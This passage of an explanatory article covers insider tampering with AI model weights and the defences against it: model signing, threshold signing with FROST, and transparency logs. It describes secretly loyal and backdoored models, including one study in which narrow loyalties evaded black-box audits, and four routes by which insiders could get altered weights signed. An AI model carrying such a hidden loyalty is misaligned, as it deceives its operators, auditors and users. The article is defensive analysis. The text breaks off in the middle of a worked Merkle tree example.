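# Transparency logs and threshold signing against insiders who can sign altered AI model weights

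## How model weights are signed, and what insiders could do with the key

Model signing attaches a digital signature to an AI model's files so that recipients can check which company issued them and whether anyone has changed them since. AI companies began to adopt it in 2025, with methods that software makers have used for decades. Someone who breaks into a download server and alters the files cannot make a matching signature, so signing protects well against outsiders. It protects much less well against insiders whose job includes signing, because they can sign altered files as easily as the proper ones.

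Two further controls are aimed at those people. Threshold signing splits the signing key among several holders so that none of them can use it alone. A transparency log is a public record of signatures that nobody can edit without others being able to notice. People disagree about whether these controls would stop a small group of insiders at an AI company or only record what the group did. Some think both take effect too late to make much difference.

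### Weights, digests and signatures

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up about 140 gigabytes, usually spread over several files. A person can learn almost nothing about how the model will behave by reading these numbers. In the 2025 blog post that launched its model signing library, Google called models "an uninspectable collection of weights", which an attacker could therefore tamper with to considerable effect.

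Computers check whether two copies of such a file are the same by comparing their digests, which are short fingerprints that a hash function computes from each file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight out of 70 billion changes the digest just as completely. This comparison is reliable only if nobody can construct a different file with the same digest.

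Matching digests show that two files are identical, but not where they came from. To show a file's origin, the vendor generates two linked numbers, a signing key that it keeps secret and a public key that it hands out. A program combines the signing key with the file's digest to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature belongs to that digest and was made by somebody with the signing key.

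Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates model signing on Granite 3.2 2B, a small language model from IBM. The signed model folder passes the check at first. After one configuration file is deleted, the same check fails with the error "Signature mismatch". Changing a single weight would also have made it fail.

### How companies sign models in 2025 and 2026

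The main standard for signing models is the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of shared software, published it in June 2025, and engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer introduced it. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signing program computes a digest for every file in the model, including the configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. The program lists the file names and digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. It puts the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model files.

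For files f₁ to fₙ, the manifest M is the list of pairs (name of fᵢ, H(fᵢ)), where H is the hash function, and the signature is s = Sign(signing key, M). A receiver's software accepts the model if s is a valid signature on M under the public key and the digest of every file on disk equals the one in M. Hashing the manifest itself gives a single digest for the whole model, as the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, notes in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), so "the digest of the weights" can mean one short value even when the weights fill dozens of files.

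OMS doesn't specify whose key makes the signature or how a receiver learns to trust it. The accompanying software offers more traditional options, but its default is Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids long-lived keys. The signer, a person or an automated job, proves an identity by logging in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate stays valid for about as long as it takes to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signing event in Rekor, its public transparency log.

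| Signing mode | What the signer needs | What the signature file carries | Record in a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore, public service | A login for the named identity | Short-lived certificate and log entry | Yes, public |
| Sigstore, private installation | A login for the named identity | Short-lived certificate and log entry | Yes, in the log that the organisation chooses |
| Certificate | A private key and its certificate | Chain of certificates | None |
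| Plain key | A private key | Public key | None |

Only the Sigstore modes record signatures in a log, and outsiders can count on being able to read that log only when the signer uses the public service. Red Hat's list of what the signature file contains in each mode includes log details only for Sigstore. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) likewise specifies a log entry only "when using Sigstore", and explains how an organisation can point the software at a private log. The plain-key and certificate modes also work with a key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request without letting the key out, but this adds nothing to any public record.

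A signature file with "sigstore" in its name is not necessarily checked against a log, because the software writes its output as a "Sigstore bundle" in every mode. NVIDIA's signature files are called result.sigstore, for instance, but the procedure in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has customers check them against a certificate that they download from NVIDIA, and it includes no log lookup.

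NVIDIA is the best-documented user of the format. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. It signs each model with a private key just before publication. HiddenLayer names Google's Kaggle, another large model-sharing site, as a second adopter. Google and Sigstore both recommend the logged mode as the default, but NVIDIA, the most prominent signer, documents the certificate mode.

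Signing model weights is also much more established than checking the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of servers. By default, KServe downloads the weights from online storage each time a copy of the model starts and runs them without checking a signature. Operators who want that check have to set it up manually.

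Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy instead of the signed files. Someone, usually a third party, has rounded the copy's weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular quantized format on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded enough about how the file was made for an outsider to reproduce it exactly from that record. The obstacle was largely poor record-keeping. For four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, they worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Until publishers record such settings, users of a quantized copy can learn very little about it from the vendor's signature on the original.

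### When the signers are the threat

According to CoSAI, the signature guarantees that nobody tampered with the files between the producer signing them and the consumer checking them. This doesn't cover changes made before signing, and it treats the producer as a single party with a single intention, which a company of several thousand people is not.

Suppose a few employees, an insider group, alter the weights to serve themselves without the knowledge of the people who are meant to approve the release. The group builds a manifest M′ from the altered files and signs it with the company's key. The receiver's software finds a valid signature on M′ and files that match M′, so it accepts them, and every step of the check has worked correctly. Liu and Tsai make the same point about a dishonest maker of quantized copies, who can sign a sabotaged file "just as validly" as an honest one, since a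 signature proves only that the file came from whoever holds the key.

Much of the advice on protecting keys is about preventing theft, and it does little against people who are authorised to use the key. A hardware module that never releases its key will still sign for an authorised operator. Sigstore's short-lived keys leave a thief almost nothing to steal, but anyone who can log in under the right identity or start the right automated job can still sign. The engineers who run the release process can normally do both.

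Besides the key, the group needs access to the model, enough computing power to retrain it slightly, and a way to put the altered weights where customers will download them. At a large vendor, three different people may sign, retrain and publish the weights, or one person with broad permissions may be able to do all three.

### Four ways to misuse the signature

What a safeguard can do depends on when the weights are altered and who knows about it. Suppose a vendor's reviewers have tested and approved a model, and one of them has recorded the digest of the weights they examined, which begins 3f9a. Anyone can later compare what the vendor signed against this reference digest. The insider group wants to substitute its own weights, whose digest begins b210.

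1. In a swap after approval, the group replaces the approved files on their way to the signing step and signs b210 under the approved name. Every customer receives the altered weights. CoSAI has this interval in mind when it warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and it advises vendors to sign at both points. Two signatures help only if different people make them and somebody compares the digests.

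2. In a one-customer release, the public gets 3f9a with a proper signature, and one buyer (a defence ministry, say) gets b210 under the same name with an equally valid one. The buyer could discover this by comparing digests with other customers. But a second digest isn't suspicious in itself, because vendors routinely publish one model in several versions for different hardware. And a buyer who uses the model over the internet, on the vendor's own servers, never holds a file to compare.

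3. With alteration before approval, the group acts while the model is still in training, for example by slipping examples into the training data. The reviewers then test the altered weights, approve them and record b210 as the reference digest. The official release is itself the altered one, and every digest matches.

4. With an order from leadership, executives tell everyone who has a part in signing to approve the altered weights. Some signers may not know what the files contain, and others may know and comply. Nobody evades the procedure, since the procedure itself produces the signature, and the people in the dark are the rest of the staff, the customers and the public.

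Comparing digests can expose weights that were swapped after approval, or an altered version released to only one customer, if someone outside the group of insiders responsible holds the reference digest and checks against it. It can't detect weights that were altered before approval, because the reference digest is then computed from the altered weights. If leadership orders the alteration, the people who hold the reference digest probably received the order too.

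Signing does not protect against weights that are altered before approval. Google writes that signing lets users trust a model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the attackers inserted their code while the company was building its Orion network software, and the company's normal release process signed the result and sent it to customers. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what can follow when a signing key leaks, but the attackers did not need the key. They were outsiders who first had to gain access, which an insider would already have.

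The timing also affects how well the group has to hide its work. Reviewers never test weights that the group swaps in after approval, so a fairly crude alteration will do, but an alteration made before approval has to pass whatever testing the vendor does.

### Why anyone would want this

*AI Integrity*, a June 2026 report, divides model subversion into three types. Systematic ideological bias slants a model's answers in a political direction. A basic backdoor is a trained response to a trigger phrase, and the model behaves normally until someone enters the phrase. The third type, the secret loyalty, has drawn the most attention in 2026.

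Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without anyone disclosing this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or, in one of the paper's examples, an executive at an AI company, which is why this report treats an order from leadership as a separate case. Under this definition, a vendor that publishes whose instructions its model puts first has not created a secret loyalty, even if the choice is objectionable.

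Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the two scales that Kwon and colleagues use to describe the scope of such loyalties. The first ranges from loyalties activated by a fixed trigger to those where the model constantly judges for itself whether to act on them. The second ranges from a single pre-set action to whatever action the model thinks would best serve the principal.

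Researchers have so far built only models with narrow secret loyalties, and nobody has yet shown that broad ones are feasible. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, retrained openly available Qwen 2.5 models to favour a principal under particular conditions. Auditors who had a realistic amount of access, and could only converse with the models, could not tell them from ordinary ones. A narrow loyalty may be enough for an insider group, because a coding model could plant a weakness in one government's software without any broader loyalty.

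An altered model is far more useful to the people behind it if it has a valid signature. Lamerton and Roger point out that governments and AI developers increasingly use AI systems in national security and to build the next generation of models. These organizations are the most likely to require signed weights, and altered weights with the real vendor's signature would meet that requirement.

### Prevented, detected afterwards, missed

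When a group of insiders tries to put altered weights into use, the attempt can be prevented, detected afterwards, or missed. The vendor's safeguards prevent it if the altered weights never run for any customer under the vendor's name, either because the group fails to get a signature or because the customer's software refuses the files. The attempt is detected afterwards if the weights run and somebody outside the group later finds out, and missed if they run and nobody outside the group does.

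The harm from altered weights depends partly on how soon someone discovers them. One customer may only have to reload one model if the discovery comes within an hour. After a year, a coding model may have written a great deal of software for a bank or an army, and replacing the weights does not repair that software. If the vendor has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. The prospect of discovery can also deter a group of insiders, but only if they expect someone to look. If they release altered weights to one customer and nobody reads the signature's entry in the public log, the attempt goes undetected even though the evidence is there.

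## The case that splitting the signing key stops the insiders

Threshold signing takes effect when insiders try to sign altered weights. The vendor splits the signing key into n shares, gives one to each of n co-signers, and sets a threshold t, the minimum number of co-signers who must take part to produce a signature. A group with fewer than t shares cannot sign the weights. Customers' software will then reject them if it checks signatures, so the attempt fails even if nobody discovers it.

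Splitting the key also forces an insider to recruit accomplices. With a threshold of three, an engineer who could otherwise sign alone has to persuade two colleagues. If each colleague independently has a 5% chance of agreeing, the first two people the engineer asks will both agree one time in 400. In the other 399 cases, at least one person who refused knows about the plan and can report it.

Splitting the signing key to stop insiders depends on the shares being the only way to get a signature, so the whole key must not exist anywhere an insider could reach.

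### What a hardware module protects against

The usual first step in protecting a key is to keep it in a hardware security module (HSM), which signs on request but never releases the key. An intruder who takes over the signing server can have things signed while the access lasts, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

A theft from Microsoft in 2023 shows what can happen without this protection. When someone logs in to an online mailbox, Microsoft's login system issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the user to the mail server. Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators linked to the Chinese government, got hold of a key that signs these tokens and used it to forge them. According to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and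 more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw led the mail servers to accept it for business and government accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did because it had written its own alert for a type of log that Microsoft sold as a premium feature at the time.

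Nobody has established how the key got out. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) described a probable route in which a signing program crashed in 2021, the saved copy of its memory contained the key, and staff moved that copy to a less protected network where the hackers controlled an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found a saved copy containing the key, though it still thought operational errors had let the key out. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key while it was being created.

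Although the crash is only a hypothesis, it illustrates the purpose of an HSM. Any copy of an ordinary program's memory can include a key held there, and an HSM prevents this by keeping the key out of that memory. The Board recommended isolated storage for keys, with dedicated HSMs where feasible, but accepted that traditional HSMs may not handle the volume of some services. That reservation hardly applies to an AI vendor, which signs a modest number of releases, while Microsoft signs tokens for logins worldwide.

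Microsoft has since followed the advice. Its *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company now keeps its token-signing keys in HSMs and has moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the system. In its November 2025 progress report, Microsoft said it had moved about 95% of the signing machines for business accounts.

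None of this would stop an insider whose job includes using the HSM, because the HSM can't distinguish the digest of the approved weights (3f9a) from that of the altered ones (b210). Some HSMs can be set to require credentials from several operators before signing, but that threshold is only as strong as the rules about who may change the settings.

The Board also advised cloud companies to log every access to the systems that hold their keys, search those logs continuously for unauthorised activity by insiders, and keep them for at least two years after a key expires. Such a log could show who asked for the signature on b210, unless the group also administers the log.

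### Sharing a secret

Threshold signing usually relies on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. So a secret can be the height of a line at x = 0, and each share can be the line's height at some other x.

Take 7 as the secret and let any two of three holders recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Choose a slope at random, say 3. The line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, and the three holders receive:

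- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret by multiplying each of their shares by a weight and adding the results. The weight for holder i is the product, over every other participating holder j, of j / (j − i). For holder 1 that is 2 / (2 − 1) = 2, and for holder 2 it is 1 / (1 − 2) = −1. So they compute 2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Holders 2 and 3 have weights 3 and −2, and compute 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

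Holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from the 10 alone, even with unlimited computing power. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on, with exactly one slope that fits each of the eleven possible secrets. For a threshold of three, the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of t uses a polynomial of degree t − 1. Real systems replace 11 with a prime number of roughly 77 digits.

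Creating the shares is a weak spot when the threat is insiders. In the simplest arrangement, a dealer generates the key, computes the shares, hands them out and is supposed to delete everything. A dealer who belongs to the insider group can keep a copy of the key and sign alone from then on. Holders can check that their shares all lie on the same curve, which would expose faulty shares but can't reveal a copied key.

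Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Each holder generates a random secret, sends every other holder a share of it, and then adds up the shares received. The signing key is the sum of all the secrets, and nobody ever sees it. A vendor that has been signing with an ordinary key needs to generate a new one this way, because any earlier copy of the old key would still work after the key was split.

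Three co-signers who leave over several years, each with a copy of a share, could also later sign together. The remaining holders can prevent this by refreshing the shares, which means adding to them the values of a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 5x. The example shares 10, 2 and 5 then become 4, 1 and 9. Holders 1 and 2 still recover 2 × 4 − 1 = 7, so the public key stays the same. An old share of 10 combined with a new share of 1 gives 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, or 8 mod 11, which is the wrong key.

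### Signing without putting the key back together

If the co-signers pooled their shares each time they signed, the computer that combined them would briefly hold the whole key, and the person who ran it could keep a copy. Threshold signature protocols produce the signature without pooling the shares. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also called RFC 9591, specifies one of the best known of these protocols, which produces a common type of signature called a Schnorr signature.

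To sign a message with key s, a single Schnorr signer picks a one-time random number r, called a nonce, and computes from it a public value R that doesn't reveal r. The signer then hashes R, the public key and the message together to get a number c, called the challenge, and computes z = r + c × s. The signature is the pair (R, z). The formula uses s only once, multiplied by c. Since s is a weighted sum of shares, each co-signer can compute one part of z, and the parts add up to z.

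In the first round of FROST, each participating co-signer i picks two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the matching public values to a coordinator, the program that passes messages between the co-signers.

In the second round, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of public values. From these, each co-signer computes the joint R, the challenge c, and a binding factor ρᵢ, which is a hash of the public key, the message, the list and the co-signer's own number. With a share sᵢ and a weight λᵢ as above, the co-signer replies

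zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ × ρᵢ + λᵢ × sᵢ × c

and deletes the nonces. The coordinator adds up the replies to get z.

We can check this with the numbers from the earlier example, where every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 11. Suppose holders 1 and 2 are signing, their nonces (the part dᵢ + eᵢ × ρᵢ) come to 4 and 1, and the challenge is 9. Holder 1 computes 4 + 2 × 10 × 9 = 184, which leaves 8. Holder 2 computes 1 − 1 × 2 × 9 = −17, which leaves 5. The replies add up to 13, which leaves 2. A single signer with the whole key 7 and the nonce 4 + 1 = 5 would get the same result, because 5 + 9 × 7 = 68 also leaves 2. The coordinator receives the replies 8 and 5 but never sees the shares or the key.

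The nonces keep the shares secret, so each must be used only once. If holder 1 reused the nonce 4 with a challenge of 3, the reply would be 4 + 2 × 10 × 3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9. Anyone who saw both replies could subtract them and solve for the share, 10. This gives an insider a reason to tamper with a colleague's random number generator. As a precaution, Connolly and colleagues have each co-signer generate nonces by hashing fresh random bytes together with the share.

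The binding factor ties each reply to one message and one set of co-signers. Earlier protocols of this kind lacked it, and attackers could forge signatures by combining replies from several signing sessions.

FROST stays secure even when the coordinator and up to t − 1 co-signers are corrupt. With a threshold of three, insiders who run the signing server and hold two shares still cannot sign b210 by themselves. But the coordinator chooses the message, and a co-signer who approves every request without checking it does not stop them. Co-signers at the cryptocurrency businesses Bybit and Drift approved transactions they had misunderstood, and thieves took the money.

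A co-signer can also spoil a signing session by refusing to reply or by sending an invalid reply. The coordinator can tell who sent an invalid reply by checking each one against the public value for that co-signer's share. The coordinator can then start again with someone else, as long as enough willing co-signers remain.

### Knowing who signed

A FROST signature looks exactly like one from a single signer, and customers check it with one public key. A version for Ed25519, a widely used signature format, works with existing Ed25519 checking software. ECDSA, another common format, needs different threshold protocols.

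The older way to require several signers is to have each sign separately. In The Update Framework, a design for securing software updates, a vendor publishes a list of public keys and a rule such as "three of these five", and the customer's software counts the valid signatures from different keys. Sigstore protects the root of its own system the same way, with five keyholders and a threshold of three.

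Separate signatures and FROST threshold signatures are equally good at stopping a group that is too small, but they differ once a group has succeeded. If an auditor finds a valid signature on b210, separate signatures show which three people's keys were used. Investigators then know whom to question, whether those people joined in, were deceived or had their keys stolen. A FROST signature from a 3-of-5 arrangement could have come from any of the ten possible trios, so the two holders whose shares weren't used can't use it to clear themselves.

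Investigators might still identify the signers if the coordinator kept the replies from the signing session, because anyone can test those replies against the individual holders' public values. But the signers may well have been running the coordinator, and they have good reason to delete the replies. Anonymity also weakens deterrence, because a wavering co-signer has less to fear if the signature doesn't show who signed.

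Five separate Ed25519 signatures take up only 320 bytes, next to perhaps 140 gigabytes of weights. The main drawback is that customers need software that knows all the keys and counts the signatures correctly. That seems acceptable for a vendor worried mainly about its own staff, while threshold signatures make more sense where customers' software accepts only one key.

### Choosing the threshold

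If each of n co-signers is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that t or more are corrupt is the sum, for k from t to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For 3-of-5 and p = 5%:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single signer. The same formula gives the chance that too few co-signers are available, and the table assumes, for illustration, that each is away or unwilling 10% of the time.

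| Rule | Corrupt signers can sign | Absent or unwilling signers block a release |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

In a 3-of-5 arrangement, three absent or refusing signers block every release, including an urgent correction to a faulty model. Vendors will be tempted to keep an emergency key for these cases. If one person can use that key, that person can again sign altered weights alone.

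The 0.12% figure understates the risk from an insider group that already exists, because it includes the cases in which nobody at the company is corrupt. If one of the five co-signers belongs to the group, the chance that at least two of the other four are also corrupt is 1.4%. If two belong to it, the chance that at least one of the remaining three will help is 14%.

The other reason is independence. Co-signers at one company share managers, friends and financial interests, and an insider chooses whom to approach. If there is also a 1% chance that something they share, such as a persuasive boss, brings in every co-signer at once, the total chance rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, almost all of it from that shared cause. Requiring all five signatures instead of three would barely reduce it. Past a certain point, choosing co-signers who have little in common does more good than adding co-signers.

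### Where the shares sit

A vendor can make its co-signers less alike by giving some key shares to people outside the company. Whether this changes anything depends on how many shares the outsiders hold and how many are needed to sign.

| Rule | Shares inside | Shares outside | Can the vendor's staff sign alone? | Can the outsiders sign alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 5 | 0 | Yes | No |
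| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 2 | No | No |

If insiders hold three shares of a 3-of-5 key, they can sign without the two outside holders. No division of a 3-of-5 key makes both sides necessary, because one side always has at least three shares. A 4-of-5 key with three shares inside requires both sides, but any two absent holders can stop a release. Separate signatures are more flexible here too, because the customer's software can require three signatures from the vendor's list and one from an outsider's list.

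The hardest test for any placement of the shares is an order from leadership to release altered weights. If every share is inside the company, the executives who give the order also employ the co-signers and can replace them. At least three of the five co-signers would have to refuse to block it, at some risk to their jobs. Splitting the key still helps somewhat, because the executives must involve at least three people, any of whom might talk, but it doesn't prevent the release.

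A large buyer, such as a defence ministry, doesn't take orders from the vendor and has a strong interest in getting unaltered weights. It would have much less interest in protecting the vendor's other customers, some of which may be its rivals. It might also be the party the altered weights are meant to serve.

An auditor could sign only the digests of weights it has tested itself, which would stop executives from substituting other weights afterwards. But if the executives submit the altered weights for testing, the auditor has to find the alteration, and in experiments, auditors who could only converse with models have failed to find narrow secret loyalties. The vendor also usually pays the auditor.

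A regulator is the hardest outside holder for executives to pressure, because they can't dismiss it. But it may be slow, and a government that wanted the model to be loyal to it would already control one share of the key. Two outside holders with different interests, such as an auditor and a regulator, would be harder to win over than one if both had to consent, but either could then delay a release.

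Even if one of these outsiders holds a share of the key, executives can abandon the arrangement and announce a new public key. The Update Framework guards against this by having software accept a new list of root keys only if enough holders of the old keys have signed it. Without such a rule in customers' software, executives can end the outsider's role whenever they want. And when the vendor runs the model on its own servers, executives may not need a signature that any outsider would check.

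Outside holders are more useful against a one-customer release. To get a valid signature on b210, the group has to show an outsider a second digest for a model that the outsider has already approved, and the outsider can ask why there are two. No placement helps against weights that somebody altered before approval, because every digest matches. *AI Integrity* treats this as the main danger. It lists insiders among the likely attackers and names training-data poisoning as the primary route.

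### Standards in 2026

FROST's specification is published but is not a formal internet standard, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge its signatures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to stop allowing signatures with that weakness by 2035. The agency's main replacement is a signature method called ML-DSA, which is harder to split among several people because a signer must discard any candidate signature that would leak information about the key and try again. A group has to do this together without revealing the discarded attempts.

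*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites complete proposals for threshold versions of many cryptographic methods, including ML-DSA. Each proposal must include a technical specification, open-source code, performance measurements and a note on patents. The signatures must pass the existing checks, so customers wouldn't need new software. Teams must prove security against co-signers who actively cheat. They must also argue that their design withstands an attacker who chooses which co-signers to corrupt as the protocol runs, which is closer to how an insider recruits accomplices.

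Through its Threshold Call, NIST wants to gather reference material on which it can base later recommendations. Brandão (2026), in *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*, told the opening workshop that the call was "not a competition for selection of a standard". NIST expected to publish a first report on this material in about 2027.

Brandão also distinguished the participation threshold, which is how many parties must take part to produce a signature, from the corruption threshold, which is the most that can be malicious without security failing. In 3-of-5 FROST these are three and two. The corruption threshold is the one that matters for stopping insiders, since another design might need five participants and still be safe against only two corrupt ones.

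Teams had to present a preview before submitting a full proposal. NIST received 26 preview papers in the first round in January, 10 in the second round in July, and 24 in the third, which ended on 13 October. Three teams' designs focus mainly on threshold ML-DSA: Mithril and Quorus from the first round, and TALUS from the second. Brandão's January overview also listed SplitForge, a server-assisted design that covers several signature methods. The Mithril and TALUS teams reported patents or pending patents that may apply to their designs.

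The call set 19 October 2026 as the date for complete proposals, but the schedule has slipped. On 20 November, NIST still planned to confirm the deadlines only after the third round of previews, and its page gave no new date.

Vendors that use separate signatures don't have to wait for this process. Five people can each hold an ordinary ML-DSA key in an HSM today, and the customer's software can require valid signatures from at least three of them.

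## The case that a public log makes secret signing impossible

A co-signer can stop altered weights before release by refusing to sign, but a public log doesn't stop anyone from signing. Its advocates rely on the insiders' need for secrecy. A secret loyalty is useful to the insiders only while customers think the model is an ordinary one, and releasing altered weights to a single customer fails once that customer learns that everyone else received different weights.

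Suppose customers' software accepts a signature only if it comes with proof that a public log contains it, much as an iPhone sends Private Cloud Compute requests only to servers whose software Apple has logged. The insider group can still sign b210, but before any customer will run it, the group has to enter its signature, under the vendor's name, in a log that outsiders can read and the group can't edit.

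This argument doesn't depend on the number of conspirators. Even if all five co-signers are conspirators, or executives order all five to sign, they can't make a signature that customers' software accepts but outsiders can't see.

### Honest or bust

The fullest version of the argument is in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015). Authorities are organisations whose signed statements many computers trust, such as publishers of software updates. An authority recruits independent witnesses and publishes their public keys along with its own. Before issuing a statement, it sends it to the witnesses, who add their signatures. The recipient's software rejects any statement with fewer than W witness signatures.

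Someone who gets hold of the authority's key must either take over W witnesses as well, which is hard if the witnesses are numerous and have little in common, or send the false statement to honest witnesses, who will keep a copy and can publish it. Syta and colleagues argue that this deters misuse even if the witnesses check nothing, because the attacker risks quick discovery, and a key that nobody can use in secret is worth less to a thief. They call this a Ulysses pact, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast, because the authority gives up in advance its ability to sign in secret.

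Bryan Ford, who co-wrote the paper, applied the idea to a dispute between Apple and the FBI. In February 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write a special version of iOS to help unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. iPhones install only software with Apple's signature, so the FBI needed Apple's cooperation. The demand was public, but Ford pointed out in *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (Freedom to Tinker, 2016) that a government could make the same demand in secret. Even if a hardware module kept the government from copying Apple's key, the government could still order Apple to sign with it and say nothing.

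Ford imagined Apple signing a weakened copy of iOS 11.2.1 under such an order. If iPhones required witness signatures, Apple would have to show the copy to the witnesses, who would see two different images with the same version number. Apple could label the weakened copy "11.2.1fbi", but the witnesses would then see a signed version that almost no customers had received. Either way, security researchers would have a reason to reverse-engineer it.

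This is the same as the one-customer release, except that the order comes from outside the company. The comparison is weaker for weights because researchers can compare two iOS images and find the code that changed, whereas two sets of weights may differ in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. An odd second release of a model would raise the same suspicion but be much harder to explain.

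Ford also accepted that witnesses usually couldn't recognise a backdoor, and that a malicious Apple employee could still slip one into the standard release. He claimed only that an attacker who does this has to leave the backdoor where any researcher might find it, for as long as people use the software. Without witnesses, the attacker can put it on one target's device and nowhere else.

### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

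Public logs of signatures came into wide use because of a failure on the web. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate. This is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to that web address. Browsers trust dozens of these companies directly and hundreds more indirectly, and Syta and colleagues note that any one of them could issue a certificate for any address.

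DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority with about 50 employees. Hackers broke into it in June 2011 and obtained hundreds of false certificates, and somebody used some of them to impersonate Google to Gmail users in Iran. The certificates were validly signed, so most browsers accepted them. Google had no way to learn that DigiNotar, a company it had never dealt with, had signed a false certificate for google.com. The fraud came to light in late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys for Google's own sites. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's systems on 3 September, and the company went bankrupt the same month.

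Browser makers couldn't ship a list of the right keys for every site on the web, so Certificate Transparency makes certificates public instead. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add it. Browsers that enforce the system refuse certificates without these timestamps. Domain owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested.

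Certificate logs are meant to detect wrongly issued certificates. When a certificate enters a log, nobody checks that the right person asked for it, and a false one works until somebody notices and acts. That took more than a year for certificates that the Croatian authority Fina issued without permission. But a logged certificate carries its issuer's signature, so the issuer can't later deny having made it.

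Ford identified two weaknesses in this design. An attacker who controlled one certificate authority and two log servers could forge a certificate that Chrome would accept, and all three might be in the same country. The browser relies on the logs' promises, so it could discover the forgery only by checking with other computers afterwards. An attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can block that check, and weakened software can switch it off once installed.

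Newer logs close part of this gap. According to the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, programs that use them check proof that an entry is in the log, whereas browsers accept a promise. He says these programs are also better protected against a log that shows different people different contents. He gives the example of Google's log for the Go programming language, which records the name, version and digest of every code package it has seen. A programmer's computer can compare each download with that record. An AI vendor could log its models in the same way.

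### How a log proves what it contains

Transparency logs use a Merkle tree to let others check an operator's promise never to edit the log. The tree combines the digests of all the entries, two at a time, until a single number, the root, is left. The root changes if any entry changes.

Real logs use SHA-256 for the combining. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that each entry has a two-digit digest, and that the rule for combining two numbers is to add three times the left one to seven times the right one and keep the last two digits. Take a log with four entries, the last of which the insider group had to add:

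| Entry | What it records | Digest of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A signature on a software package | 21 |
| 2 | A signature on another package | 58 |
| 3 | The vendor's signature on the approved weights, 3f9a | 73 |
| 4 | The vendor's signature on the altered weights, b210 | 35 |

- Entries 1 and 2 combine to 3 × 21 + 7 × 58 = 469, which leaves 69.
- Entries 3 and 4 combine to 3 × 73 + 7 × 35 = 464, which leaves 64.
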